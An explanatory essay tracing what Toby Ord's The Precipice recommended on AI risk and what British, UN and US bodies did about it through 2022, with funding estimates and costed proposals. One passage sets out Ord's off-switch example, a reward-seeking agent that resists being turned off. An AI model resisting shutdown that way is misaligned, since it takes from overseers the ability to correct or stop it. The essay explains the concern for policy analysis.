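# Public funding of AI safety since The Precipice (2020): what was recommended and what governments did

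## The Precipice and public spending on AI safety in 2020

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* is a book about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. It came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March, as Covid-19 was spreading widely in both countries. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued that technology had grown powerful enough to end humanity's future while human wisdom had grown only falteringly. He counted advanced artificial intelligence among the largest risks, and an appendix lists recommendations for policy and research, some of them about AI.

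Governments have since founded AI safety institutes, met at international summits and paid for some research of the kind Ord wanted. Judging whether they did what he asked requires knowing what the field spent around 2020, who paid, and what officials then thought of the risk. The same information is needed to judge whether his book, or people who shared its outlook, helped bring this about. That is harder to establish, because a government can adopt the same policy for its own reasons.

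### Ord and the ideas behind the book

Ord's early work was on global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. He also helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. The movement later became the main home and funder of work on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

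An argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who taught Ord at Oxford, explains the idea behind longtermism. As The New York Review of Books recounts, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the biggest moral difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last one per cent would also prevent all future generations.

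When the book appeared, Ord was already advising the British Prime Minister's Office on existential risk, as well as the World Economic Forum and the AI company DeepMind. He therefore had some access to government before its publication, which makes the book's effect harder to isolate.

### One in six and one in ten

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. He considered "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human ones) the largest risk, at one in ten. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each.

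Episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) records how Ord arrived at the AI figure. He put the chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 per cent. If they did, he thought humanity had an 80 per cent chance of coming through still in charge of its future. The remaining 20 per cent chance of a bad outcome, multiplied by the 50 per cent, gives an overall risk of about 10 per cent.

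The first of those numbers had some support from a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers, who on average gave even odds that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey gave less support to the second number. Half of the respondents put at least a 5 per cent chance on the long-term effect of such AI being "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, though this wording does not match Ord's definition exactly. Using 5 per cent in place of Ord's 20 lowers the product to one in forty, which is a quarter of his figure but still alarming.

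Ord asked readers to treat his estimates as showing the right order of magnitude and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird thought even this margin was too narrow for such a subject. Ord's main AI scenario is a system that seizes control, but he also mentions the deliberate misuse of powerful AI and a gradual shift of power from people to machines. Aird could not tell whether the one-in-ten estimate included these.

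Another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, estimated the risk separately in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the argument into premises, assigned each a probability and arrived at about 5 per cent by 2070. A year later he raised this to more than 10 per cent. His estimate is in the same range as Ord's, but he took his definition of existential catastrophe from Ord and both relied on personal judgement, so the agreement only weakly supports either estimate.

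A one in ten chance of catastrophe within a century is a threat to people already alive. A government that believed this estimate would have reason to spend money on the problem even if it didn't accept longtermism.

### What alignment research tries to do

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. Alignment research is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A system can be aligned with one person, an institution or humanity as a whole, according to the definition in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field.

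Ord illustrates the alignment problem with a standard example, the off switch, in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book published in Nautilus. Engineers train some AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function sets how much reward each outcome earns and training makes the agent better at obtaining it. Suppose such an agent becomes very capable and its operators want to turn it off. The agent would collect no further reward once off, so a plan that keeps it running will score higher than one that lets the operators reach the switch. The pursuit of reward is therefore enough to make the agent resist being switched off, even though its designers never asked for self-preservation and it has no fear of death.

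Ord argued that human values are too complex and subtle to write into the reward function by hand, and that researchers were not close to inferring them in full from human behaviour. People also disagree with one another and change their minds.

This picture suited the AI of the late 2010s, when game-playing agents led the field. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from about four years after the book, Ord accepted that the scenario does not directly apply to language models, which are not inherently agents. Language models are also trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. Ord thought the remaining problem was making them care about right and wrong.

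In the book's chapter on AI, which a reader later posted online as *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord wrote that "very few people" were working on the core problem of alignment, and that those who urged caution typically wanted more research on it rather than regulation. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, 48 per cent thought society should give safety research more priority and 12 per cent thought it should give less.

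### Who paid for the research

Private donors paid for most of the work that the available estimates cover. The earliest detailed count is AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar. It adds up the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. In 2014 there were essentially two, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Ord was a research fellow, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Together they spent $1.75 million. Spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and doubled again to $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some programme on the subject. Grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit to which Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015, helped smaller technical projects to start. Companies' safety teams were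 tiny, and Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers at the end of 2016. Farquhar forecast spending of $10.5 million for 2017, which he described as "a very loose guess".

A much larger donor, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), was by then entering the field. The foundation mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, it made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and increased its giving considerably from about then. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a more recent survey of donors, describes it as by far the biggest funder in the field.

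The best-known estimate of spending on AI safety just before the book comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the effective altruism careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It estimated that the movement's donors gave about $40 million a year to work on risks from AI as of 2019, a tenth of their total giving of $416 million. Global health received $185 million. 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because the foundation often pays out several years' money at once, then added a guess of $30 million a year from all other donors to longtermist causes and to the movement itself. Those causes received about $120 million in total, so Open Philanthropy supplied about three quarters of their funding. Its share of the AI money was probably similar, though 80,000 Hours gives no separate breakdown.

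The only figure for 2020 is Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million, which Stephen McAleese reports in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally he last updated in January 2025.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | Spending by organisations explicitly working on existential risk from AI | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.6m | The same, with a rough cost for company researchers | AI Impacts |
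| 2017 | $10.5m | Forecast on the same basis | AI Impacts |
| 2019 | $40m | Giving by effective altruist donors, mostly averaged over 2017–2019 | 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | $10m–$50m | Spending on reducing risk from AI | Ord, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |

The rows are not directly comparable, so they don't form a single growing series. The $40 million is largely an average that includes 2017, when Farquhar expected spending of barely a quarter of that. Some of the gap may be real growth in 2018 and 2019, but some must come from the method, since Farquhar tried to count money when researchers spent it and 80,000 Hours worked from grants. Farquhar also based his company figures on conversations with researchers and a flat guess of $300,000 per person, while 80,000 Hours left out company spending and called its numbers "extremely rough estimates". The field probably had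 low tens of millions of dollars a year in 2020. McAleese's total for 2024, which leaves out the companies' own safety teams, is $111 million.

There appears to be no published estimate of the share that came from governments in 2020. The existing counts could hardly have produced one, because 80,000 Hours looked only at people who gave as part of the effective altruism movement, and Farquhar left out mainstream computer science on topics such as verification and transparency. Public research agencies fund some of that work, and some of it may well have made AI safer.

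The nearest substitute is McAleese's estimate for 2023. He estimated that, before new government grants, about $1 million a year went to academic AI safety research that effective altruist funders had not paid for, such as a doctorate on a government stipend. That would be 2 or 3 per cent of the $40 million that came from donors. But his range ran from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much related research one counts, and at the top of that range universities and their public funders would have outspent the philanthropists. Public money was therefore a very small part of the field if AI safety means work aimed at existential risk. Its share is unknown if the term covers anything that makes AI more reliable.

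### British policy before the book

By 2020 British politicians had studied AI at some length, focusing mostly on systems already in use. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this history. In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee worried about biased systems and wanted careful scrutiny of AI tools, but thought further study should come before regulation. In its 2017 industrial strategy, the government promised leadership in the "safe and ethical use" of data and AI, but without a law specific to AI. In 2018 ministers set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to encourage responsible uses of AI. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has received longtermist money, but the parliamentary record supports their account.

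The fullest official statement was *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee, drawn from the upper chamber of Parliament, began work in June 2017 under Lord Clement-Jones. Its members wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They meant prejudice built into automated decisions, opaque systems, job losses and the hold of large technology companies over data. They asked for new ways to audit datasets and a review of data monopolies, and judged AI-specific regulation "not appropriate at this stage". They also proposed a global summit on norms for AI.

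On research funding, the committee came closest to Ord's concerns when it recommended that grant-making bodies require AI researchers to show awareness of how others might misuse their work. This recommendation added a condition to existing grants but no new money for safety. The members knew of the institutes that studied existential risk. They cited a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI from a group that included Ord's institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but they cited it for a point about fraudulent emails.

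The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a London think tank's response published the day after the report, criticised the committee for passing over superintelligence. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) that November, Lord Rees, the astronomer who co-founded the Cambridge centre, welcomed the report as "timely and balanced" and said that AI was still at "the baby stage". Ord wrote in 2020 that current and foreseeable systems posed no threat to humanity at large. He and the committee differed mainly over whether a danger that looked decades away called for immediate work.

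The most prominent official mention of extreme risk in these years came from Boris Johnson at the United Nations General Assembly, a few months after he became prime minister in July 2019. He asked whether AI would bring helpful robots for an ageing population or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". According to Ritchie and colleagues, the speech led to no immediate change in policy.

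## What the book asked governments to do about AI

Appendix F of *The Precipice* lists the roughly fifty policy and research recommendations that Ord makes throughout the book. Four are under the heading "Unaligned Artificial Intelligence". Two of these are to "foster international collaboration on safety and risk management" and to "explore options for the governance of advanced AI". The other two are for technical research on aligning advanced AI with human values and on other aspects of the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

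He gave two examples of this other safety research, secure containment and tripwires. Secure containment means running a system where it cannot affect the outside world. Tripwires are automatic checks that stop a system, or alert its operators, when it shows signs of danger.

The list for AI is short, given that Ord considered AI the largest risk. The book has ten items on asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars combined, although he put the total natural risk at about one in 10,000 over the century, a thousandth of his figure for AI.

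Three of the appendix's general recommendations also bear on AI. Ord recommended exploring new international institutions for reducing existential risk, "both incremental and revolutionary". He wanted each major power to appoint a senior official to register and respond to existential risks that are realistically foreseeable in the next 20 years. He also wanted better horizon-scanning, the organised search for new and unexpected risks. A few other general recommendations could apply to AI indirectly, such as investigating whether to make it an international crime to deliberately or recklessly impose a risk of human extinction. Such a law could in principle cover an AI developer.

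### How specific the requests were

The book's AI recommendations include no sum of money, organisation or date. They are also not specific to governments, since a company or a charity could do the research. The table compares them with two of Ord's requests on weapons.

| Recommendation | Who would act | What would count as done |
|---|---|---|
| International collaboration on AI safety | Not stated | Not stated |
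| Options for governing advanced AI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Alignment research | Not stated | Not stated |
| Other AGI safety research | Not stated | Not stated, though with two examples |
| New international institutions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Senior official for existential risk | Each major power | The post exists |
| Better horizon-scanning | Not stated | Not stated |
| Stronger Biological Weapons Convention | Its member states, by implication | Budget rises from $1.4 million to $80 million, with more staff and a power to investigate breaches |
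| Renewal of the New START nuclear treaty | United States and Russia | Renewal before the treaty lapses in February 2021 |

There were decent reasons for this in 2020. Ord proposed $80 million for the Biological Weapons Convention to bring its budget into line with that of the chemical weapons treaty. The convention already existed and had a staff of four. AI had no treaty whose budget governments could raise, and no sister organisation whose budget could serve as a guide. Ord thought that "dozens" of people worked on alignment, and a field that small would have struggled to spend a large grant well. A detailed research programme might also have aged badly, since language models soon displaced the game-playing agents he had in mind.

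Ord was also deliberately cautious. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the appendix consisted mainly of research recommendations and that he was less certain about policy, because it is very easy to create policy that does active harm. He thought people who correctly diagnose a big problem often spend much less time on the solution and promote the most obvious one. He wanted the book to stand the test of time. Yet he criticised academics for offering practical-sounding recommendations that "no government could take ownership of", and his own AI recommendations nearly fit that description. He told Andy Fitch in a Los Angeles Review of Books interview that it "remains to be seen" which institutional changes would help most.

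However, almost any later activity could count as following these recommendations. A government would have explored options for AI governance whether it held one workshop or spent a billion pounds. Some governments could have claimed success before the book came out, because in May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles that included safety, which is arguably international collaboration on the subject.

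It was much easier to judge whether governments had acted on New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in April 2020, Ord gave its renewal as an example of how concrete and simple policy could be. The two countries renewed it in February 2021, after Joe Biden took office and just before it was due to expire. Comparable detail on AI did not appear until June 2021, when Ord and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience made costed proposals to the British government in *Future Proof*.

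### What the list left out

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations*, a set of comments written in April 2020 and posted later, welcomes all four AI items but says some kinds of research are missing. These include work on what human values are, how they are structured and which parts of them matter, and "agent foundations", the theoretical study of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favoured. The comments also call for more formal statements, and more criticism, of the arguments that AI is an existential risk. They acknowledge that Ord may have meant his two research items to cover values and agent foundations, or may not have found a brief way to make such work sound actionable to policymakers.

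The missing criticism matters most for public spending. A finance ministry that hears an estimate of one in ten has good reason to pay someone to challenge it before paying for much else. *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Kritika Maheshwari's review of the book, for example, draws on the philosopher Tim Crane, who doubted that success at tasks with clear goals, such as winning at Go, showed that general intelligence was achievable. Crane's example of an activity with no single goal was conversation, which language models have since become very good at, so the objection looks weaker now than it did in 2020. Still, a publicly funded programme of criticism could have worked through this objection and others at little cost.

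Another gap is the misuse of AI by people. The four items are under a heading about unaligned systems, and Ord made no recommendations specifically about dystopias, which he grouped with nanotechnology and several other dangers in a category of risk he put at one in fifty. According to the April 2020 comments, this is about twenty times his figure for nuclear war, which has seven recommendations. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord described how a small group might use surveillance and other advanced technology to make its rule permanent, but nothing in his AI list directly addresses that.

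The list also does not mention binding rules for AI companies or official tests of their models. Such tests probably fall under governance or "other aspects" of safety, but only because the wording is so broad.

### The case for public money

Ord's best-known illustration of how little the world spends on existential risk is a comparison with ice cream. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) repeated it in the month the book came out, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, an account of a seminar there, reports that he opened his talk with it. The book puts the ice cream market at $60 billion in 2018. Maheshwari puts spending on existential risk at less than a thousandth of a per cent of the world's annual output, which was about $86 trillion in 2018. That is less than $860 million, so the world spent at least seventy times as much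 on ice cream.

The comparison with ice cream holds only for "targeted" work on existential risk. Ord counts climate change among the existential risks and recommends research on clean energy, and the world was already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in renewable power. Including that money would make spending on existential risk far larger than spending on ice cream. The comparison is safer for AI alone, because even $50 million, the top of Ord's range for spending on AI risk in 2020, is less than a thousandth of the ice cream market. The book also compares the tens of millions of dollars going to AI safety with the billions going to make AI more capable. This is perhaps the more useful comparison for a government because both sums concern the same technology.

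Ord suggests that the world should eventually spend between 0.1 and 1 per cent of gross world product on protecting itself, or roughly $86 billion to $860 billion a year at 2018 levels. He doesn't divide this sum by risk or by country, so it can't be used as a target for public spending on AI.

Ord explains the neglect of existential risk partly by the fact that safety from it is a public good. People benefit from a public good whether or not they have paid for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Companies have trouble selling such goods, which is why governments usually pay for street lighting and national defence. The EA Forum's *Public goods*, an encyclopedia entry that cites the book, uses protection from existential risk as its example of an "intergenerational global public good", one that benefits people all over the world and across many generations.

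Markets undersupply public goods, and single states do too when the beneficiaries live all over the world. Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's population, so if British taxpayers fund research that makes AI safer for everyone, they pay the whole cost and people in Britain receive less than a hundredth of the benefit. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay. Future generations would also benefit, which makes Britain's share smaller still. Even if all the world's governments acted together, they would spend too little if they considered only people now alive.

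On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Ord applied this reasoning to cooperation between states. Each country might accept the burden of greater security if the others did too, but refuse to go first, so he wanted international institutions through which they could commit together. He expected any country that tried to slow technology alone to fail for the same reason, because others would keep advancing. He advised the few people who cared about the long-term future not to argue against technological progress, since they would probably just annoy those they hoped to persuade. That may be why Appendix F contains no request to slow AI development.

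Andrew Leigh, an Australian Treasury minister, later put the argument in economic terms in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He writes the probability of extinction as p(A, D), which rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the capacity to defend against it. Companies and states have strong incentives to build A because it brings profit or strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of D goes to rivals and to people not yet born. The ordinary public-good argument is that such incentives leave safety underfunded, and Leigh adds that they also push more money into dangerous capability.

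The argument for public funding is weaker for everyday alignment work, because a company whose chatbot ignores instructions will lose customers and so has its own reasons to fix the problem. The argument is stronger for research that would also benefit competitors, or that matters only in a rare disaster that no company expects to pay for. Even undersupplied research can still get some funding without governments, as it did before 2020, when private donors funded most of the field.

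A government can accept most of these recommendations without caring about distant generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that one prominent longtermist argument goes too far, because it would justify reducing existential risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. Democratic governments can't base policy on that argument. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

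Such an analysis starts from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Suppose that each of Britain's roughly 67 million people would pay £1,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. A programme that cut the risk of a fatal AI catastrophe by that amount would be worth £67 billion to them, excluding any benefit to foreigners or descendants. In his lecture, Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who used the same kind of valuation to estimate how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. With no weight on future generations, some versions of Jones's model support spending 1 per cent of GDP every year, and his baseline version supports more than 8 per cent.

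These large numbers depend on whether spending can actually reduce the risk. Maheshwari questions this using Ord's comparison of his one-in-six estimate to Russian roulette. She asks whether abandoning the development of dangerous AI altogether would remove one bullet, or two, or three, and how anyone could tell. Ord doesn't estimate how much risk each of his recommendations would remove, so a government could carry out all of them without knowing how much safer it had made anyone.

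### Separating uptake from attribution

With requests this broad, a judgement about what governments did with them has to answer four separate questions:

1. Does the government's action match the recommendation?
2. How large was the action, in money, staff or legal force?
3. Did it come after the recommendation?
4. Did the recommendation, or the people who promoted it, help to cause it?

Uptake means that a government did what a recommendation asked, for whatever reason. The answers to the first three questions show whether that happened and on what scale. Attribution is the further claim that the recommendation or its advocates helped cause the action. It needs separate evidence, such as an official's testimony, a government document that cites the proposal, or the appointment of an advocate to the team that made the decision.

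If a government did something after the book recommended it, that is weak evidence that the book was the cause. Appendix F also recommends that the United States rejoin the Paris climate agreement, which the country did in February 2021, less than a year after the book came out. But Biden had promised this in his election campaign, so Ord's recommendation is unlikely to have been the reason.

The AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 meets the test for uptake. It addressed the risks of advanced AI, which matches Ord's request for international collaboration on safety and risk management. It was also substantial diplomacy, since 28 countries and the European Union signed its declaration, and it took place more than three and a half years after the book came out.

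It is unknown whether Ord's call helped to bring about the summit. *The Precipice Revisited* describes other events in the year before it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made the public aware of how far AI had progressed. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, called on governments to respond to existential risk from AI, and then joined many other prominent figures in a public statement about extinction. The House of Lords committee had also proposed a global summit on AI norms in 2018, two years before the book came out. As evidence of some influence, Ord notes that Boris Johnson quoted *The Precipice* in a speech to the United Nations as prime minister in 2021, and that a later prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the summit in 2023. The quotation shows that the book was known in Downing Street, but it is weak evidence of why Sunak held the summit.

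## 2021 and 2022: costed proposals and the first official references

In June 2021 Ord followed his general recommendations with a plan for the British government. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) listed steps for the government to take within twelve months and estimated what many of them would cost. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London policy institute led by Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, published the report. Mercer and Dannreuther had both worked in Whitehall.

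They wrote it for a coming spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. Covid-19 had cost Britain more than £300 billion in 2020 alone, and they expected public interest in preventing the next disaster to fade. They wrote about "extreme risks", which include both existential risks and catastrophes that might kill a tenth of the world's population. This broad category let them argue mostly from national security and the cost of the pandemic.

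Three specialists contributed to the chapter on AI: Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Ord's institute at Oxford; and Jade Leung, a policy adviser at OpenAI who later joined the British government's AI safety institute. Haydn Belfield, also of the Cambridge centre, contributed to the chapter on research. The AI chapter covers misuse, accidents, and slower changes to political and economic structures, so it includes some dangers that Ord had left out of his AI list in *The Precipice*.

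### The proposals and their costs

The AI chapter has five proposals, and two of the four in the research chapter concern AI.

| Proposal | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Track progress in AI research | £600,000 |
| Bring technical AI experts into government | £1.5m |
| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lives | £200,000 |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command | None given |
| Change the military definition of autonomous weapons | None given |
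| Fund computing for beneficial uses and safety research | About £35m |
| Increase funding for AI safety research | None given |
| **Total of the costed items** | **About £37.3m** |

The £600,000 would help officials measure how fast AI was advancing and how it was affecting society. A new unit at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation or at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, could do this, or the government could expand the Centre's existing monitoring. Some of the money would go to outside research projects on the same questions. The proposal was a specific version of the horizon-scanning Ord had recommended in the book.

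Ord and colleagues modelled their scheme for experts on TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists in congressional offices. They wanted to put AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service, create technical posts in departments such as defence and the Home Office, and train existing officials. They also wanted a fund that agencies could draw on for salaries. At £100,000 each, £1.5 million would have paid for only fifteen people.

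Stress-testing means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. The proposal covered every stage from development to retirement, and included "white hats", friendly hackers who would attack the government's own systems. It focused mainly on AI used by the state, particularly in defence. It did not include government testing of companies' most capable models before release, which later became the centre of British policy. The proposal on computing came closest, suggesting auditing commercial AI systems as one use for the computing power.

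Two of the uncosted proposals were for the Ministry of Defence. Ord and colleagues wanted it to work out how Britain could credibly promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders to launch. Britain would then make the promise and press other countries to do the same. Given the history of nuclear near misses, they thought automation would raise the risk of an accidental launch without a proportionate benefit. They also wanted the ministry to replace its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon in development would have met that standard, which made it hard for Britain to discuss the subject with governments that used the term more broadly.

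The £35 million computing fund was by far the largest item. Many advances in machine learning depend on large clusters of specialised chips, which universities and charities could not afford. The fund would give researchers free or subsidised access. Safety was one of its purposes, along with medical research, energy efficiency and open-source alternatives to commercial models. Ord and colleagues did not reserve a share for any of them, so a government could have followed the recommendation and spent all the money on medical research.

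The fund made up about 94 per cent of the £37.3 million, and the other three costed items came to £2.3 million. Another chapter proposed a £5 million regulator for the safety of military software, including AI, which would bring the total to £42.3 million. The report does not show how these figures were calculated.

At 2021 exchange rates, £37.3 million a year was roughly $50 million, more than the $40 million that 80,000 Hours estimated effective altruist donors gave to work on AI risk in 2019. So one medium-sized government could have matched those donors with what Ord and colleagues called "an insignificant sum" in a spending review. But most of the British money could have gone to work unrelated to safety.

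*Future Proof*, which Ord wrote with colleagues, is much more specific than his book. It usually identifies a department or institution that could act, and it has a deadline. It is less specific about technical safety research, the subject of two of the book's four AI recommendations. It "strongly" recommends more money for this research and suggests three possible channels, including the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a new £800 million funding body, but it does not say how much more. The Treasury could therefore have paid for every costed item without funding any alignment researchers.

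Their evidence that safety research was underfunded was also weak. They cited Farquhar's 2017 count, which was four years old by then and left out mainstream computer science.

Ord and colleagues also expanded on the book's proposal for a senior official responsible for existential risk. They recommended a Chief Risk Officer with power to assign each risk to a minister, supported by small units in departments and an independent institute to check their work. They estimated that this would cost £8.3 million a year.

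### Four areas of safety research

Although they gave no sum, Ord and colleagues did describe what the new safety research should cover.

- **Alignment** research, as they described it, looks for training methods that give AI systems the goals people intend.
- **Robustness** research tries to make systems behave well in situations unlike their training. A vision system trained on clear photographs may fail in fog, or an attacker may alter an image to fool it.
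- **Interpretability** research examines what happens inside a model. If researchers could understand how it reaches its answers, they would have a better basis for deciding when to trust it.
- **Assurance** research looks for strong evidence that a system is reliable. Engineers can check some conventional software against a precise specification, but a neural network's behaviour comes from a vast number of values set during training, so the usual methods rarely work.

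Robustness is different from assurance, because a model might be robust without anyone being able to show it. The operator of a power station would need both.

The four areas were close to mainstream machine learning, which made them easier for an ordinary research council to fund. They left out containment and tripwires, which were Ord's examples in the book, as well as the theoretical work on agents and human values requested in the comments of April 2020. Ord and colleagues also argued that funding this research would make Britain more competitive, because states and companies would want safe systems and Britain would have expertise in safety.

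### Three official texts in September 2021

Three months later, Boris Johnson quoted Ord at the United Nations General Assembly (Johnson 2021, *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*). He said that the average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humans have existed for about 200,000, which would make humanity 16 on the scale of an eighty-year life. He then credited "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" with the line that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble", but did not name *The Precipice*.

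The trouble Johnson meant was climate change. Britain was about to host the COP26 conference in Glasgow, and he asked other countries to act on coal, cars, finance and trees. He mentioned AI once, as a way to improve food production, and made no commitment on its risks. He had said more about the dangers of AI in his 2019 speech to the Assembly, which included the remark about terminators, but he gave that speech before the book came out.

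Earlier that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had presented *Our Common Agenda* (2021), which was closer to Ord's concerns. He wrote that some risks to humanity had become existential and that governments should prepare for them without waiting to agree on definitions. He proposed a report on global risks every five years, a "Futures Lab" to improve forecasting, and a special envoy for future generations. He also proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of arrangements for bringing leaders together in a major global crisis.

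Guterres was more tentative about AI. He suggested that a future agreement on digital technology "could also promote regulation" of AI to align it with shared global values. His examples of the next possible disaster included a pandemic, a cyberattack and technology "gone awry", but not AI by name. He could start the forecasting work with his own staff, but the larger proposals needed member states' agreement. He thought better governance of global public goods did not require new institutions, whereas Ord had wanted governments to explore them.

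The British government addressed the risk from AI most directly. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is mainly a ten-year plan for economic growth, but in a short section on safety near the end, the government said that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. In an earlier passage, ministers said that their first concern was the effects of existing systems, but that it was also critical to steer AI in a "human-aligned direction". This was a clear change from 2018, when the House of Lords committee had set aside superintelligence to focus on risks it considered more mundane.

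The commitments were more modest than the language. The Office for AI, the team responsible for AI policy, would coordinate a cross-government assessment of long-term risks. Officials would set up horizon-scanning for AI safety within six months. Over a longer period, they would work with defence, national security and leading researchers to understand how to prevent catastrophic risks.

Several of these promises resemble the proposals in *Future Proof*, but with less money or action attached:

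| *Future Proof*, June 2021 | *National AI Strategy*, September 2021 |
|---|---|
| Spend £600,000 a year on tracking AI progress | Monitor progress in a "more precise and timely" way |
| Spend £1.5m a year on bringing in technical experts | Evaluate the technical expertise in government |
| Spend about £35m a year on computing | Assess the value of research infrastructure and review the country's computing needs |
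| Increase funding for safety research | Support safety through the emphasis on AI theory in a research programme still to be launched |

The government gave no sum in its section on safety, but it reported investing more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014, including £250 million for AI in the health service and £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles. None of the listed investments was specifically for safety research, although some of the money may have reached it. Ord and colleagues had praised one of these investments, the £46 million Turing AI Fellowships, for enabling work on AI safety and robustness.

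### Regulation and law in 2022

The UK government made progress on other parts of its strategy over the next ten months. In a July 2022 press release, it cited scholarships, new visa routes for skilled workers and an AI Standards Hub, which would help companies and researchers use and shape technical standards. These measures mainly supported industry and skills. The hub might have made AI products more reliable, but its work was very different from research on controlling systems more capable than people.

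That month the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. The department wanted regulators to act where there was "clear evidence of real risk" and to concentrate on high risks "rather than hypothetical or low risks". In the accompanying statement to Parliament (Hansard, *AI*, 2022), ministers made their commitment to helping AI companies "innovate, grow, and flourish" central to the policy.

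The new approach didn't strictly contradict the strategy. Ministers had made the Office for AI and the security departments responsible for long-term risk, and were now telling regulators how to deal with products in use. A government can reasonably study a danger before it regulates. But losing control of a highly capable AI system was still hypothetical in 2022, so regulators who followed this instruction had little reason to work on it.

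The policy also gave no regulator the job of examining a general-purpose model before companies built products on it. Ritchie and colleagues explain that the government wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so a health regulator would examine a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator would examine a lending system. The department promised to consider whether new institutions should oversee the regulatory system and anticipate future challenges. At the time, the Alan Turing Institute found that existing regulators lacked AI expertise and resources, and coordinated poorly.

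Political turmoil then slowed the work. Johnson announced his resignation that summer, and his successor, Liz Truss, left office after 49 days. The government had planned to publish a full white paper on AI regulation in early 2022 but did not publish it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the debate.

In June 2022, US Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which covered extreme risks in general. It became law in December as part of the annual defence bill. ChatGPT had come out a few weeks earlier, but the senators had written the act and a committee had approved it before then.

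The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' version of the bill, described in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), required the president to set up a committee of senior officials from across government to help assess global catastrophic and existential risks within a year and every ten years after that. Officials would then plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe and test the plan in a national exercise.

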